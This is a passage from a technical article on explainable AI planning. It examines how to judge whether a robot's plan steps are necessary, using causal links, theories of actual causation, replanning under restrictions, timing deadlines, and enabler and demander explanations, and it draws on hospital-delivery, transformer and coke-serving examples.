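The simple test proves that nine of the robot's ten steps are necessary. It can't prove this for step 9, the second drive to the ward, because step 4 also brings the robot there before the medicine is delivered. The stronger test uses the steps already proved necessary. Step 6 has to happen, and it takes the robot away from the ward. Step 9 is the only later step that brings the robot back, so the plan needs step 9 too. All ten steps are now proved necessary, so the plan is perfectly justified, and there is no need to check any of the 1,023 groups.

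In the benchmark plans, the simple test certified 58 per cent of the steps on average and the stronger one 86.5 per cent. Neither test certifies any step in the door plan, because the goal fact "door closed" has two possible sources, step 2 and the initial state, and the reasoning stops there.

### Two badges for one lock

Suppose the robot also picks up a spare badge just after it arrives in the kitchen. Either badge opens the pharmacy, so "take badge" and "take spare badge" each make "robot has badge" true. The robot can skip either step and still unlock the door, so neither step is well-justified, even though the plan must contain at least one of them.

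The nearest-producer rule leaves step 1 without a link and credits the spare, which changed nothing because the robot already had a badge. Fink and Yang illustrate the same fault with an example in which someone pours hot water from a kettle into a cup and puts the cup in a microwave. Microwaving is the last step that makes the water hot, so it is backward justified, although the water was already hot. They compare this to two researchers independently making the same discovery, in which case the second usually gets no credit.

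Deleting redundant steps one by one also doesn't settle whether the early step is needed, because the result depends on the order of deletion. A program that works forward from the beginning of the plan deletes the first badge and must then keep the spare, while one that works backward from the end deletes the spare and keeps the first. If one badge costs more to fetch, a method that minimizes cost will drop that one. If the costs are equal, the choice is arbitrary, and a person who sees only the reduced plan won't learn that either badge would have worked.

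Sreedharan and colleagues avoid crediting the wrong step by accepting only what they call required causal links. A link is required if no other step before the consumer could have supplied the fact, including steps earlier than the producer. With two badges, neither link meets this condition, so neither badge step gets a causal explanation. But the explanation then also omits the fact that the robot needs a badge. In the extreme case, where the goal is merely to have a badge and the plan is to take both, the plan works but contains no well-justified step, which leaves nothing to explain.

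A better answer for this plan covers the two badges as a group. The robot needs one of them to unlock the pharmacy, and either would do. There may also be a reason for the second badge that the model does not include. A person might want the robot to carry a spare in case it loses the first, but the spare has no value in a model where badges never get lost.

The order given to the robot that serves coffee and water also asks for each drink by name, so removing either step breaks the plan, and both are well-justified. But a removal test can't settle which step to credit for "drink served." Lindner and Olz suggest dropping the language of purpose in such cases and stating only that both actions result in a drink having been served. They credit Farrell and Ware with analyzing the same problem in narrative planning, where a program plans a story's events and must choose among several links that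 could each explain an event. The choice matters more in a story, because readers infer a character's motives from what the character's actions seem to be for.

### What theories of actual causation add

The question of which of several sufficient events brought about an outcome is older than plan explanation. Philosophers and computer scientists study it under the name of actual causation. The best-known formal account, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, describes a situation with variables and equations. For the badges, let B₁ mean that the robot takes the first badge, B₂ that it takes the spare and U that it can unlock the pharmacy. Then

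U = B₁ ∨ B₂,

and all three are true. Changing B₁ alone makes no difference to U, which is why the simple removal test fails. Halpern and Pearl allow the test to take place under a changed background. If we suppose that the robot had not taken the spare, the first badge decides the outcome, so it is a cause, and by the same argument so is the spare. Halpern later revised the definition so that the test may hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Under the revised version, neither badge is a cause by itself. The cause is the pair, and each badge is a part of it.

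Neither result reflects the order of events, because the equation doesn't mention it. We can add a variable N for "taking the spare gave the robot its first badge":

N = B₂ ∧ ¬B₁,  U = B₁ ∨ N.

N is false in the actual plan. If we hold it at false and remove the first badge, the robot can't unlock the pharmacy, so the first badge is now a cause by itself. The spare isn't, because removing it changes nothing. This matches the intuition that the spare made no difference, but the match comes from adding N, which requires someone to decide beforehand that it matters which badge came first.

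Definitions for action theories, in which the model is a sequence of actions and their effects, already account for the order of actions. Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski proposed one for the situation calculus, a logical language for describing change. Roughly, they look for the action after which a fact became true and stayed true, then do the same for the conditions that action depended on. The pharmacy becomes unlocked at the unlocking step, which requires a badge, and the robot has had a badge since step 1, so the first badge counts as a cause and the spare does not. For simple facts like this one, the rule that picks the earliest producer since the fact last became true gives the same result.

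The two approaches disagree about the door plan. Tracing back through the sequence makes both steps causes, since closing the door achieved the goal fact and opening it made closing possible. In Halpern and Pearl's framework, closing the door is a cause of its being closed at the end, because it would otherwise have stayed open, but opening it is not a cause, because the door would also have ended up closed if nobody had opened it. Neither approach shows whether the robot could have skipped both steps. Theories of causation can divide responsibility among steps that were each enough, but to find out whether a plan needs a step, one still has to remove steps and check whether the goal is reached.

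### Needed in this plan or in every plan

The removal tests all show what happens if the robot leaves something out of its plan and changes nothing else. But a person who asks whether a step is necessary may want to know whether the robot could have done the job some other way.

A landmark, in the usual sense, is a fact or action that occurs in every solution of a planning problem. "Pharmacy unlocked" is a landmark of the hospital problem because no plan can fetch the medicine without it. The drive from the kitchen to the ward is not a landmark, even though the ten-step plan fails without it. The nine-step plan collects both items first, so it goes from the kitchen to the pharmacy instead.

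The badge can also be necessary for the plan but not for the task. If the only badge is in the office, every solution includes taking it. Suppose instead that there is a spare in the kitchen, which the robot leaves there. The ten-step plan is unchanged and still fails without step 1, so step 1 is well-justified and the plan is perfectly justified. But "take badge" is no longer a landmark, because the robot could also complete the task in ten steps by driving to the kitchen first and taking the spare.

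A program can test whether every plan must include the action by forbidding it and running the planner again. If no plan exists without the action, it is a landmark. If the best plan is now longer, the action saves time, as the rock sample did in Fox and colleagues' rover example. If the new plan is equally good, the planner could have chosen either plan.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) based the explanation method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* on replanning of this kind. They first asked 15 people to put questions about plans from three planning scenarios. Of the 168 questions, 75 were of the type "Why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?", more than twice as many as any other type. To answer such a question, their system adds the user's alternative to the model as a constraint, has the planner solve the restricted problem and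 shows the new plan beside the old one.

Forbidding the step and replanning is a different test from removing it, and the two can suggest opposite conclusions. With the unused spare in the kitchen, deleting step 1 leaves the robot stuck at a locked door, while forbidding it leads to a plan that is just as short. Krarup and colleagues use the same category for people who want to know what the step does for this plan and people who suspect that a better plan exists without it.

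Replanning also takes much more computation. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder than NP-complete, and proving that no plan exists can require an exhaustive search. A timeout therefore doesn't prove that the action is a landmark. Finding a new plan doesn't prove that the old step was pointless either, because a planner that accepts the first plan it finds may return a better or worse one for reasons unrelated to that step. In the hospital, a planner that can't use the office badge might happen to find the route that visits the ward only once and return a nine-step plan. The plan would be shorter because of the route, but a user comparing the two plans could easily think it was shorter because it left out the badge.

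## Why the reason for an early step is hard to see

Even when every test shows that the plan needs step 1, a nurse who reads the robot's ten steps may not see what the badge is for. A program finds the link from step 1 to step 7 in a single pass, but the nurse has to realize that step 7 requires a badge, remember that the robot picked one up six lines earlier, and be sure the robot still has it.

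### Distance and mixed goals

The span of a causal link is the number of steps between its producer and its consumer. Twelve of the sixteen links in the hospital plan run from one step to another. Five have a span of 0, five have a span of 1, and one has a span of 2. The link from the badge to the lock has a span of 5. Someone who looks only two lines ahead will find a use for every step except the two deliveries, which serve the goal directly, and the badge.

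Most of this distance comes from the lunch. If the robot had to deliver only medicine, it would take the badge, go to the pharmacy and unlock it, and the span would be 1. The lunch adds four steps in between, none of which requires a badge. A reader who sees the robot go to the kitchen in step 2 may reasonably assume that the plan starts with the lunch and expect the badge to be used there, perhaps because the kitchen is locked too. Nothing in the next four lines rules this out.

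A planner that minimizes the number of steps doesn't favor short spans. It may put the digital badge's download first or just before the lock. Both plans have ten steps, but the second hardly needs explaining. So whoever presents a plan can sometimes make the reason for a step obvious by choosing another valid order. That doesn't work for the physical badge, which the robot has to take before it leaves the office.

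### What the list of steps leaves out

A plan lists changes. The robot gets the badge in step 1 and nothing happens to the badge afterwards, so no later line mentions it. To be sure the robot still has it at the pharmacy, the reader has to check that none of the five steps in between takes it away. Planners also usually print only the names of actions, without their preconditions. The name "Unlock pharmacy" doesn't say that unlocking requires a badge, so the reader can't find the step that needs the badge by scanning the plan for the word.

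Printing the full state after each step is a partial remedy, because it shows that the robot keeps the badge but not when the badge matters. "Robot has badge" would appear ten times, since no step makes it false, and it would look the same after step 8, when no later step requires it, as after step 3. The reader needs to know that the badge matters from step 1 to step 7, which Tate's table recorded as a range. In a larger problem, the printed states would also contain many irrelevant facts.

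### How readers connect distant events in a story

Psychologists have studied a related problem in stories, where readers also have to connect events that are far apart. Tom Trabasso, Paul van den Broek and others described understanding a story as finding a path of causes from its opening to its outcome. They count event A as a cause of event B if, in the circumstances of the story, B would not have happened without A. This is closer to the removal test than to a causal link, and it covers motives as well as physical causes.

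Bloom, Fletcher and colleagues (1990), in *An on-line assessment of causal reasoning during comprehension*, tested how readers find such a path with a limited short-term memory. They assumed that a reader can connect two events only while holding both in mind. They hypothesized that after each sentence, readers keep in mind the latest clause that has a cause in the story but no consequence yet, because the next sentence is most likely to follow from it. In one of their texts, a boy called Danny wants a bicycle, needs $50, gets a paper route and buys the bicycle. The story has 33 causal links, and a reader who follows this strategy can find 22 of them without searching long-term memory.

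Twenty-five students read eight such stories of about 155 words each. They saw one word at a time and pressed a button for the next, so the computer could record how long they spent on each. The average was 247 milliseconds per word. Bloom and colleagues then tested which features of the 158 clauses predicted reading time.

| Feature of the clause | Extra time per word |
|---|---|
| Each link to an earlier clause in the same sentence | 33 ms |
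| Each link to a clause that the reader should still have in mind | 58 ms |
| Ends a sentence with no link to anything in mind | 68 ms for each causal link back to the missing cause |
| Ends a sentence that achieves a goal no longer in mind | 10 ms for each causal link back to the goal |
| Each further link that only a memory search could find | no effect |

The last row matters most for the badge. Making a connection takes time, so the lack of extra reading time suggests that readers did not make these connections. None of the 25 students showed the effect. This evidence is indirect because it relies on the theory to determine what each reader had in mind at each point. Reading times can also miss a small effect.

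The two rows above it show that readers do look back when a sentence has no apparent cause, or when it achieves a goal they have stopped thinking about. Step 7 of the hospital plan seems unlikely to trigger the first kind of search. The robot has just arrived at the pharmacy in step 6, which is part of what makes unlocking it possible, so the reader already has a cause in mind and may not notice that step 7 also depends on step 1.

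A search might not find the badge anyway. Bloom and colleagues' results suggest that readers search backward along causal links from what they have in mind, and stop when they find something that makes sense of the sentence. From step 6, the links lead back through steps 4 and 2 to the initial state. They never pass through step 1, because its only link to another step is the one the reader is missing. This is an extrapolation, because Bloom and colleagues tested stories and not plans.

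Readers do connect distant events when the text gives them a reason to. Huitema, Dopkins and colleagues (1993), in *Connecting Goals and Actions During Reading*, ran three experiments with passages that stated a character's goal early and then moved to other matters. Readers slowed down when the character later did something inconsistent with the goal, so the action had brought the goal back to mind. *Inferred goals in narratives* (2003) used adapted versions of these passages, some of which only implied the goal. Its measurements of reading time, recall and eye movements are evidence that readers also infer unstated goals as they read.

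Causal connections can stay in memory after reading. In the three experiments of *Network Representations of Causal Relations in Memory for Narrative Texts* (1993), people recognized a statement from a story faster if they had just seen another statement causally related to it, whether the two were neighbours in the text or further apart. Distance in the text therefore doesn't prevent readers from storing a causal link, provided they make the link.

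The reason for an early step is easier to see in a story than in a plan. Huitema and colleagues' readers learned the goal before the action, whereas the nurse reads "take badge" without being told which delivery the step is for. The goals in Bloom and colleagues' stories were also nested, so that Danny gets the job to earn money for the bicycle, whereas the robot has two independent goals, and the steps for one interrupt the steps for the other. Stories can also include reminders. When Danny goes to the shop, the text mentions his "hard-earned money", which points back to the paper route. A plan could do the same with "unlock pharmacy with the badge from the office", but planners don't produce steps in this form.

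Someone who stops at step 1 and asks what it is for must instead predict a consequence. *Different kinds of causality in event cognition* (Parra and Radvansky, 2026) describes the evidence on such predictions as mixed. Some studies find that readers reliably connect an event to its earlier causes but don't reliably infer what will follow from it. If that applies to plans, the nurse is more likely to understand what the badge is for when she reaches the lock than when she reads step 1, provided she still remembers step 1.

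Parra and Radvansky also used data from earlier experiments to examine what makes an event memorable. In one, 89 people read short stories and then wrote down everything they could recall. Increasing an event's number of consequences by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of recall by 1.66, while the same increase in its number of causes multiplied them by 1.18. When 230 people answered questions about a novel they had read earlier, often in high school, the multipliers were smaller, at 1.18 for consequences and 1.07 for causes. In a third set of data, consequences again mattered more on the first day of testing, but on the second day the difference was too small to be reliable.

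Their explanation is that each consequence makes readers think of the earlier event again, which strengthens the memory. In the hospital plan, three later steps depend on going to the pharmacy in step 6. Only one depends on taking the badge, and it comes six steps later, so nothing refreshes the memory of the badge before then. The evidence is correlational, though. Parra and Radvansky point out that events with many consequences may be remembered better simply because they are more striking, as falling off a bicycle is more striking than riding it home.

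### The two deadlines of an early step

A nurse who has found the link to the lock may still wonder why the robot takes the badge so early. The reason is step 2, when it leaves the office, and not the lock. In general, a step whose result serves a later step has two deadlines:

latest time = the earlier of (when its result is first required, when it stops being possible).

The robot needs the badge at step 7, but fetching it stops being possible at step 2. A causal link records only when the result is needed, so it fully explains the timing only if that deadline comes first. When the step stops being possible long before its result is needed, giving the true reason for the step makes its timing look stranger. Knowing that the robot won't use the badge until step 7 gives the nurse more reason to ask why it doesn't fetch it later.

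In Krarup and colleagues' study, 24 of the 168 questions people asked (14 per cent) were about timing. Of these, 10 were about why one action came before or after another, and 14 were about why an action happened at a certain time or inside or outside a certain period.

### The transformer and the evening peak

The transformer in Fox and colleagues' practical example has both deadlines. Reversing its current in the early afternoon allowed the network to meet the evening demand without overheating its lines. Fox and colleagues explain that the planner acted early because a lightly loaded network leaves more room to redirect the flows. By the evening, demand was so high that the network could no longer be reconfigured. The example comes from *An extension of metric temporal planning with application to AC voltage control* (2015), by Chiara Piacentini and others. Fox and colleagues give no figures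 for it.

The following figures are invented. The load is 50 megawatts (MW) at 14:00, rises evenly to 65 MW at 16:00, and then rises evenly to 90 MW at 18:00. The operator can switch the transformer only while the load is below 60 MW. The network can carry 100 MW if the transformer has been switched and 80 MW if it hasn't.

| Time | Load | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 50 MW | the planner makes the switch |
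| 15:20 | 60 MW | switching stops being possible |
| 16:00 | 65 MW | the load starts to rise faster |
| 17:12 | 80 MW | the network needs the switch from now on |
| 18:00 | 90 MW | evening peak |

The load rises by 15 MW in the first two hours, so it takes 10/15 of 120 minutes, or 80 minutes, to rise from 50 to 60 MW, and the operator must switch by 15:20. The load rises by 25 MW in the next two hours, so it takes 15/25 of 120 minutes, or 72 minutes, to rise from 65 to 80 MW, and it reaches 80 MW at 17:12. The operator therefore has to switch almost two hours before the network needs the result.

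A full answer to "why switch so early?" has to include both deadlines. The operator needs to switch to prepare for the evening peak, and can't wait until 17:00 because switching becomes impossible at 15:20. Neither deadline explains why the plan has the switch at 14:00 rather than 15:00, because the model allows any time before 15:20. An operator might prefer 14:00 in case the forecast is wrong. If the load runs 5 per cent above the forecast all afternoon, it reaches 60 MW at about 14:57, and a switch planned for 15:00 comes too late. But a planner that treats the forecast as certain can't have chosen 14:00 for that reason.

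*Combining a Temporal Planner with an External Solver* (Piacentini, Alimisis and colleagues, 2013), an earlier paper on the same kind of problem, shows why an ordinary causal link is hard to find here. Its planner was given a forecast of demand and planned a day's operation for one zone of an electricity network. It could change transformer settings, raise or lower generator output, connect or disconnect lines and cut off some customers. Throughout the day, it had to keep the voltage at every junction within 6 per cent of its reference value and the power in every line below a limit.

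One of the sample plans has five lines. One starts a day-long check on the limits, and the other four step down transformer settings. The goal is to reach the end of the day without breaking a limit. The plan doesn't list the changes in demand, because they happen at fixed times whatever the planner does. A reader therefore sees a transformer change at time 8.501 but not the evening peak it prepares for.

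Methods for extracting causal links would not help much either. Only the check relies on the transformer settings, and it starts before any of them change, so it is not a later step in the usual sense. It is also the consumer for all four transformer changes, so each would get the same explanation, "so that the network stays within its limits". The model also doesn't list an action's exact effects, because changing one transformer affects voltages throughout the network. A separate program calculates the voltages after each change, and the action descriptions include only rough, hand-written estimates to guide the search.

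Piacentini and colleagues describe the missing reason in logical terms. Let c be a limit that must hold, t a change in demand at a fixed time and s a fact about the network, such as the present setting of a transformer. Suppose that the change in demand would break the limit if the setting stayed as it is:

t ∧ s → ¬c.

Since t will happen and c has to hold, s has to be false by then:

t ∧ c → ¬s.

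Some action must therefore change the setting before t. In the invented example, t is the load passing 80 MW, c is the limit on what the network can carry and s is the old position of the switch. This gives the first deadline, 17:12. The second depends on when the operator can make the change, which Piacentini and colleagues' model may not state. Its only precondition for changing a transformer is that no other change to that transformer is in progress. If changing it under a heavy load would break a voltage limit, a program must calculate the flows to detect this.

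The planner's search had a similar problem. A heuristic that estimates how much work remains before the goal normally guides the search, but it originally did not account for future changes in demand. Because all the limits held at the start, it always estimated that no work remained. Piacentini and colleagues changed the heuristic to work back from the end of the day and, wherever a change in demand would break a limit, add an earlier action to prevent the breach. This calculation identifies the event that makes an action necessary, which is what the operator needs to know, but they used it to guide the search and did not propose showing it to anyone.

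### Forbidding the early placing and replanning

When nobody has written down the second deadline, a program can look for it by trying a later time for the step. It can use Krarup and colleagues' method of restricting the model and replanning, but forbid only the early placing instead of the whole action. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) applies the same idea to systems that combine separate actions with continuously changing quantities, such as the speed of a car. His questions include what happens if an action may occur only before, or only after, a certain time.

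A modeller can impose such a restriction with one extra fact. To rule out switching before 16:00, the modeller adds the fact "it is late enough", which becomes true at 16:00, and makes it a precondition of the switch. The planner needs no changes. Piacentini and colleagues do the reverse to make their check start at the beginning of the day, giving it a precondition that soon becomes false.

The answer depends on which later time the user asks about. If the user asks why the switch doesn't happen at 15:00, the planner finds a plan with the switch at 15:00 that works just as well, so the model contains no reason for the earlier time. By 16:00, the load has already passed 60 MW and the operator can't switch before the peak. If the planner may cut off customers, it can still find a plan that reduces the load by up to 10 MW between 17:12 and 18:00. Waiting until 16:00 would then leave 4 megawatt-hours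 of demand unmet by the time of the peak. If the planner may not cut anyone off, no plan exists.

To find the last possible moment, the program can repeat the test at different times. Suppose it may not cut anyone off. It tries 16:00, which fails, then 15:00, which works, then 15:30, which fails, halving the remaining interval each time. Four hours contain 240 minutes, so about eight runs find the deadline to the minute. Halving works because any plan that obeys "not before 15:00" also obeys "not before 14:30". Sarwar's tool also uses repeated halving, but to find the best alternative plan by a measure such as total duration.

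As when the user forbids an action, the new plan may differ in more than the point in question. Suppose the nurse asks why the robot doesn't load the lunch before it takes the badge. The best plan that obeys this order goes to the kitchen, loads lunch, returns to the office for the badge, fetches the medicine and then makes both deliveries. It has ten steps, the same as the original plan, so taking the badge first seems to save nothing. But the original plan makes a separate trip to deliver lunch early, and the new one doesn't. A fair comparison applies the same requirements to both:

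| Requirement | Badge first | Badge after loading lunch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 steps | 10 steps |
| Lunch delivered by step 5 | 10 steps | 11 steps |

In each row, taking the badge later adds one step. The original plan is at the bottom left of the table and the planner's first answer is at the top right, so the two effects cancel out when these plans are compared. In Krarup and colleagues' framework, the user can add restrictions after seeing a new plan, so the nurse could also require an early lunch and get the eleven-step plan. But she would first have to notice that lunch arrives later in the new plan.

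Fox and colleagues had earlier proposed a more local method, in which the program follows the original plan up to the disputed point, makes the user's choice and replans from there. They warned that the planner might undo the choice. The robot could go to the kitchen without the badge, drive straight back and then carry out the original ten steps, for a total of twelve. Forbidding a return to the state before the choice prevents this, but the planner can still rejoin its original plan a few steps later. Fox and colleagues suggest comparing the two routes, here by number of steps, up to the point where they meet.

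### What replanning costs and what a failure means

Answering each question takes at least one more run of the planner, and finding a deadline takes several. On a rural network with 61 junctions and up to 21 transformers, Piacentini and colleagues' planner examined fewer than 60 states per plan and spent about 0.06 seconds on each state. At three or four seconds per plan, eight runs would take about half a minute. But a restricted problem can be much harder than the original, especially if it has no solution.

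If the planner runs out of time, the user still doesn't know whether the early placing is necessary. The problem is more serious in hybrid systems because planning for them is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. Sarwar points out that when a planner fails on such a problem, the user can't tell whether no plan exists or the planner just couldn't find one.

Sarwar responds by adding a separate check that tries to prove that no plan exists. The check tests whether the system can reach the goal within a fixed bound, while allowing for small numerical deviations from the model. A negative result rules out plans within the bound but not longer ones. This would be enough for the transformer, because the bound can cover the whole evening and a plan that begins after the overload is useless. The hospital robot has no deadline, so a check with a bound of fifteen steps would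 not rule out a sixteen-step plan.

Even a proof that no later time works doesn't explain why. An operator who learns that no plan has the switch after 16:00 knows that waiting is impossible, but not that the 60 MW limit is the obstacle. To explain why a problem has no solution, Sarwar uses irreducible infeasible sets. These are groups of constraints that can't all hold together, although they can as soon as any one of them is dropped. If cutting off customers is not an option, the invented example contains such a set:

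- the operator may not switch before 16:00
- the operator can switch only below 60 MW
- the network can carry only 80 MW without the switch
- the load follows the forecast, from 65 MW at 16:00 to 90 MW at 18:00

The first is the user's own suggestion, and the other three together explain why it fails. The four also show what would have to change for a later switch to work. For example, equipment that the operator could switch at 70 MW would move the deadline from 15:20 to 16:24.

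## When a chain of causal links gives the wrong reason

A program can follow the chain of causal links from a puzzling early step and present it as the reason for that step. In the door plan, this produced a bad reason, "the robot opens the door so that it can close it", but both steps were useless and a program could delete them. Lindner and Olz describe plans in which every step is necessary and every link is correct, but the chain still gives a reason that nobody would accept.

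### Serving the last coke

Someone asks a robot to serve a coke from the fridge and to make sure that there is always coke in the fridge, which has room for only one. The robot serves the coke and then refills the fridge. The plan has four causal links:

- (initial state, coke in fridge, serve coke)
- (serve coke, coke served, goal)
- (serve coke, no coke in fridge, refill fridge)
- (refill fridge, coke in fridge, goal)

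Explanation systems usually turn a link (A, e, B) into a sentence such as "the robot does A to achieve e, which enables B". For the third link, this gives "the robot serves coke to achieve there being no coke in the fridge, which enables refilling it", or "the robot serves coke in order to refill the fridge". The link is correct, because the robot can't refill a full fridge, but the robot didn't serve the coke for that purpose. The empty fridge is a side effect that the robot then has to fix.

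A program might avoid this by preferring links that lead directly to a goal, such as the link from serving the coke to "coke served". Lindner and Olz show that this doesn't always work. If the goal is for the robot to get paid, which requires having served the coke, neither link from serving leads directly to a goal, so the program has no basis for choosing between them.

The robot could also avoid mentioning purpose and say that serving coke results in an empty fridge, which enables refilling. This is true, but Lindner and Olz suspect that a robot that talks this way will seem less like a competent agent with intentions.

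The next inference joins two links into one. From (A, x, B) and (B, y, C), a program infers (A, y, C). The result often sounds right. If turning on a coffee machine enables someone to press the button, and pressing the button produces coffee, then they turned on the machine to get coffee. But joining the last two links of the coke plan this way gives "serving coke achieves there being coke in the fridge". Even with neutral wording, this is false on any reading, because serving the coke takes it out of the fridge.

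Strictly, the joined link is wrong for the coffee machine too, since coffee isn't one of the effects of turning it on. The summary is acceptable only as the weaker claim that there would have been no coffee if nobody had turned on the machine. The corresponding claim about the fridge is false, because there would have been coke in it even if the robot had never served any.

### An apology without a link

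In another example from the paper, a robot reaches its destination by passing very close to a person, which violates a social norm. Its goal is to be at the destination with no outstanding violation, so it apologizes, which cancels the violation in this simple model. The obvious explanation is that the robot apologizes because it passed too close.

No causal link connects the two steps, because passing by makes "violation" true but apologizing doesn't require a violation. The usual extraction methods therefore never find the connection. Under Islam and colleagues' ordering labels, this pair is threat–producer, because passing by undoes "no violation" and the apology restores it for the goal. But that label explains why the apology has to come second, not why the robot apologizes at all.

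### Enablers and demanders

Lindner and Olz distinguish two roles a fact can play for a later step. An enabler makes the step possible, and a demander makes it necessary. The empty fridge is both, because the robot can refill the fridge only if it is empty and has to refill it because it is empty. The violation is only a demander.

They define a demander by a counterfactual test. Take a plan A₁, …, Aₙ and a fact e that holds just before step Aₜ. Then e is a demander of Aₜ if

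some selection of the steps Aₜ₊₁, …, Aₙ, in their original order, would reach the goal if e were false at that point.

In other words, the robot could have skipped Aₜ if e had been false. The definition doesn't mention preconditions, so it also works for the apology. A precondition that isn't a demander is a proper enabler. Two kinds of link follow:

- enabler link (A, e, B): A produces e, and e is a proper enabler of B
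- demander link (A, e, B): A produces e, and e is a demander of B

The initial state can again be the producer, and the goal can be the consumer of an enabler link. For the two examples, the definitions give these links:

| Producer | Fact | Consumer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| initial state | coke in fridge | serve coke | enabler |
| initial state | coke not served | serve coke | demander |
| serve coke | coke served | goal | enabler |
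| **serve coke** | **no coke in fridge** | **refill fridge** | **demander** |
| refill fridge | coke in fridge | goal | enabler |
| initial state | not at destination | pass by | demander |
| pass by | at destination | goal | enabler |
| **pass by** | **violation** | **say sorry** | **demander** |
| say sorry | no violation | goal | enabler |

An enabler link becomes "A results in e, which enables B", and a demander link becomes "A results in e, which requires B". The robot can now explain that serving coke results in there being no coke in the fridge, which requires refilling it, and that passing close by results in a violation, which requires saying sorry. Both explanations are correct, though their wording is stiff.

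Whether a fact only enables a step or makes it necessary can depend on the goal. If a robot carries a chair from the office to the hallway because someone wants it in the hallway, the chair's being in the office only enables the step. But if someone just wants the chair out of the office, the step is necessary because the chair is there.

The test correctly classifies "robot has badge" as an enabler of unlocking rather than a demander, because if the hospital robot had no badge just before step 7, it still couldn't get into the pharmacy.

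The test also finds more distant reasons when it is applied to step 1 itself. If the pharmacy had been unlocked from the start, the robot could have skipped both taking the badge and unlocking the door, so "pharmacy locked" is a demander of taking the badge. The other three demanders are that the robot doesn't have the badge, that it doesn't have the medicine, and that nobody has delivered the medicine. These four demanders are the negations of the four facts in the badge chain. "The pharmacy is locked, which requires taking the badge" is a good answer for the nurse, and it leaves out no reasoning that she needs.

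This works less well for a step that serves two goals. Step 4, the first drive to the ward, is needed both to deliver lunch and to continue to the pharmacy. If someone had already delivered the lunch, the remaining steps would still include no other way out of the kitchen, so "lunch not delivered" isn't a demander of step 4. The only demander is that the robot isn't in the ward, which the nurse already knows.

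### What the test assumes and what it costs

Lindner and Olz assume that the plan contains no superfluous steps. Without this assumption, almost any fact can count as a demander, because the robot could have skipped the step. The problem arises in their door-opening demonstration because the printed model lets the robot drive through a closed door. The definition then makes "the office is quiet" a demander of opening the door, because if the office had been noisy, driving through and having the door closed would have been enough. Adding "door open" to the preconditions of driving removes this false reason.

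The test also takes much more computation than extracting causal links. Lindner and Olz prove that deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete. They do this by translating a standard logic problem into a plan with two steps for each logical variable, one that makes it true and one that makes it false. When the fact being tested is changed, at most one of the two steps can remain. A selection of steps that reaches the goal then corresponds to truth values that solve the logic problem.

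Early steps are the worst case for a program that tries every selection, because more steps come after them. For step 1 of the hospital plan, it has to consider up to 2⁹ = 512 selections for each fact. For the first step of a thirty-step plan, the number is over 500 million.

Lindner and Olz ran their method on a real robot with a three-step plan. Computing all the links and their sentences took 120 milliseconds, and the program has to do this only once, after planning. That is fast enough for a plan this short, but it is little evidence of how long a longer plan would take. The robot gave the demander first and then what the step enabled. If the demander came from a step more than one place back, the robot added the word "earlier", which at least shows that the reason is not in the previous line.

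They don't explain how to choose which of two steps to credit when both supply the same fact, or when a program may join links to summarize a plan. They also didn't test the explanations on users, so they don't know whether a robot should explain a step before, during or after doing it, or only when someone asks. Pointing at the empty space in the fridge might explain a step better than a sentence would.

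### The boulder and the hiker

Philosophers have long argued about whether causation is transitive, meaning that if a causes b and b causes c, then a causes c. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, argues that it is not. In one of his examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, and it passes just over the hiker's head. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive.

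His equations for this case also fit the fridge. Let F mean that the boulder falls, D that the hiker ducks and S that the hiker survives:

D = F,  S = ¬F ∨ D.

For the fridge, F means that the robot serves the coke, D that it refills the fridge and S that there is coke in the fridge at the end. In both cases, S is true whether or not F is. The first event creates a problem and leads to its solution, so it makes no difference to the outcome. Halpern's *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to be Transitive* gives an everyday case with the same structure. Hot weather raises a person's body temperature, which makes the body cool itself back to normal, but nobody would say that the weather caused the normal temperature.

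The philosopher David Lewis held that causation is transitive because this handles cases like one that Hitchcock uses, in which a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee doesn't. The victim would have died either way, so the death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot. But it does depend on the trainee's bullet being in the air, which in turn depends on the shot. Lewis defined causation as a chain of such dependences, so the trainee counts as a cause of the death. The same definition also makes the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival.

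Hitchcock replies that we can count the trainee's shot as a cause of the death without relying on a chain of causal links. The supervisor didn't actually shoot, and if we hold that fixed, the victim would have lived had the trainee not fired. In the boulder case, if we hold fixed that the hiker ducks, the hiker survives with or without the boulder, so the same test doesn't count the boulder as a cause of survival.

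A defender of transitivity can add the boulder's position, one metre from the hiker's head, to the model of the boulder case. If we hold that position fixed and suppose that the boulder never fell, the hiker has no warning, doesn't duck and dies, so the fall seems to have saved the hiker. Hitchcock answers that a boulder that appears in mid-air without having fallen is too far-fetched to include in the model. If someone had hidden a boulder launcher in the hillside, the possibility would be real, and the falling boulder would have saved the hiker by making them duck in time.

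The demander test has no such safeguard. It changes one fact and leaves the rest alone, even if the resulting state is impossible. For example, showing that the robot's absence from the ward is a demander of step 9 requires supposing that the robot is in the ward and at the pharmacy at once. The test gives a sensible answer here, but its definition doesn't guarantee one.

The boulder example comes from an early draft of *Two Concepts of Causation*, in which Hall proposes a compromise. He argues that "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, where the second event would not have happened without the first. The other is production, where one event helps to bring about another. Only production is transitive. In one of his examples, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have stopped Suzy from bombing a target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but his shot doesn't produce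 it.

This would block the bad summary of the coke plan. Serving the coke removes something that would have prevented the refill, much as Billy does, so it doesn't produce the refill. But unlocking the pharmacy also only removes an obstacle, and in that case the summary is right. A program that joined only links of production would reject both the coke chain and the badge chain, so Hall's distinction is too strict for explaining plans, where many early steps remove obstacles.

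In *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, Beckers and Vennekens instead propose that an event can be a cause only if its absence would not also have caused the same outcome. The boulder's fall fails this test because the hiker's survival would also have been caused by the boulder not falling. Serving the coke fails too, since if the robot hadn't served it, there would have been coke in the fridge because nobody had taken it out. Taking the badge passes, because not taking it would have done nothing to get the medicine delivered.

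### When the middle can be skipped

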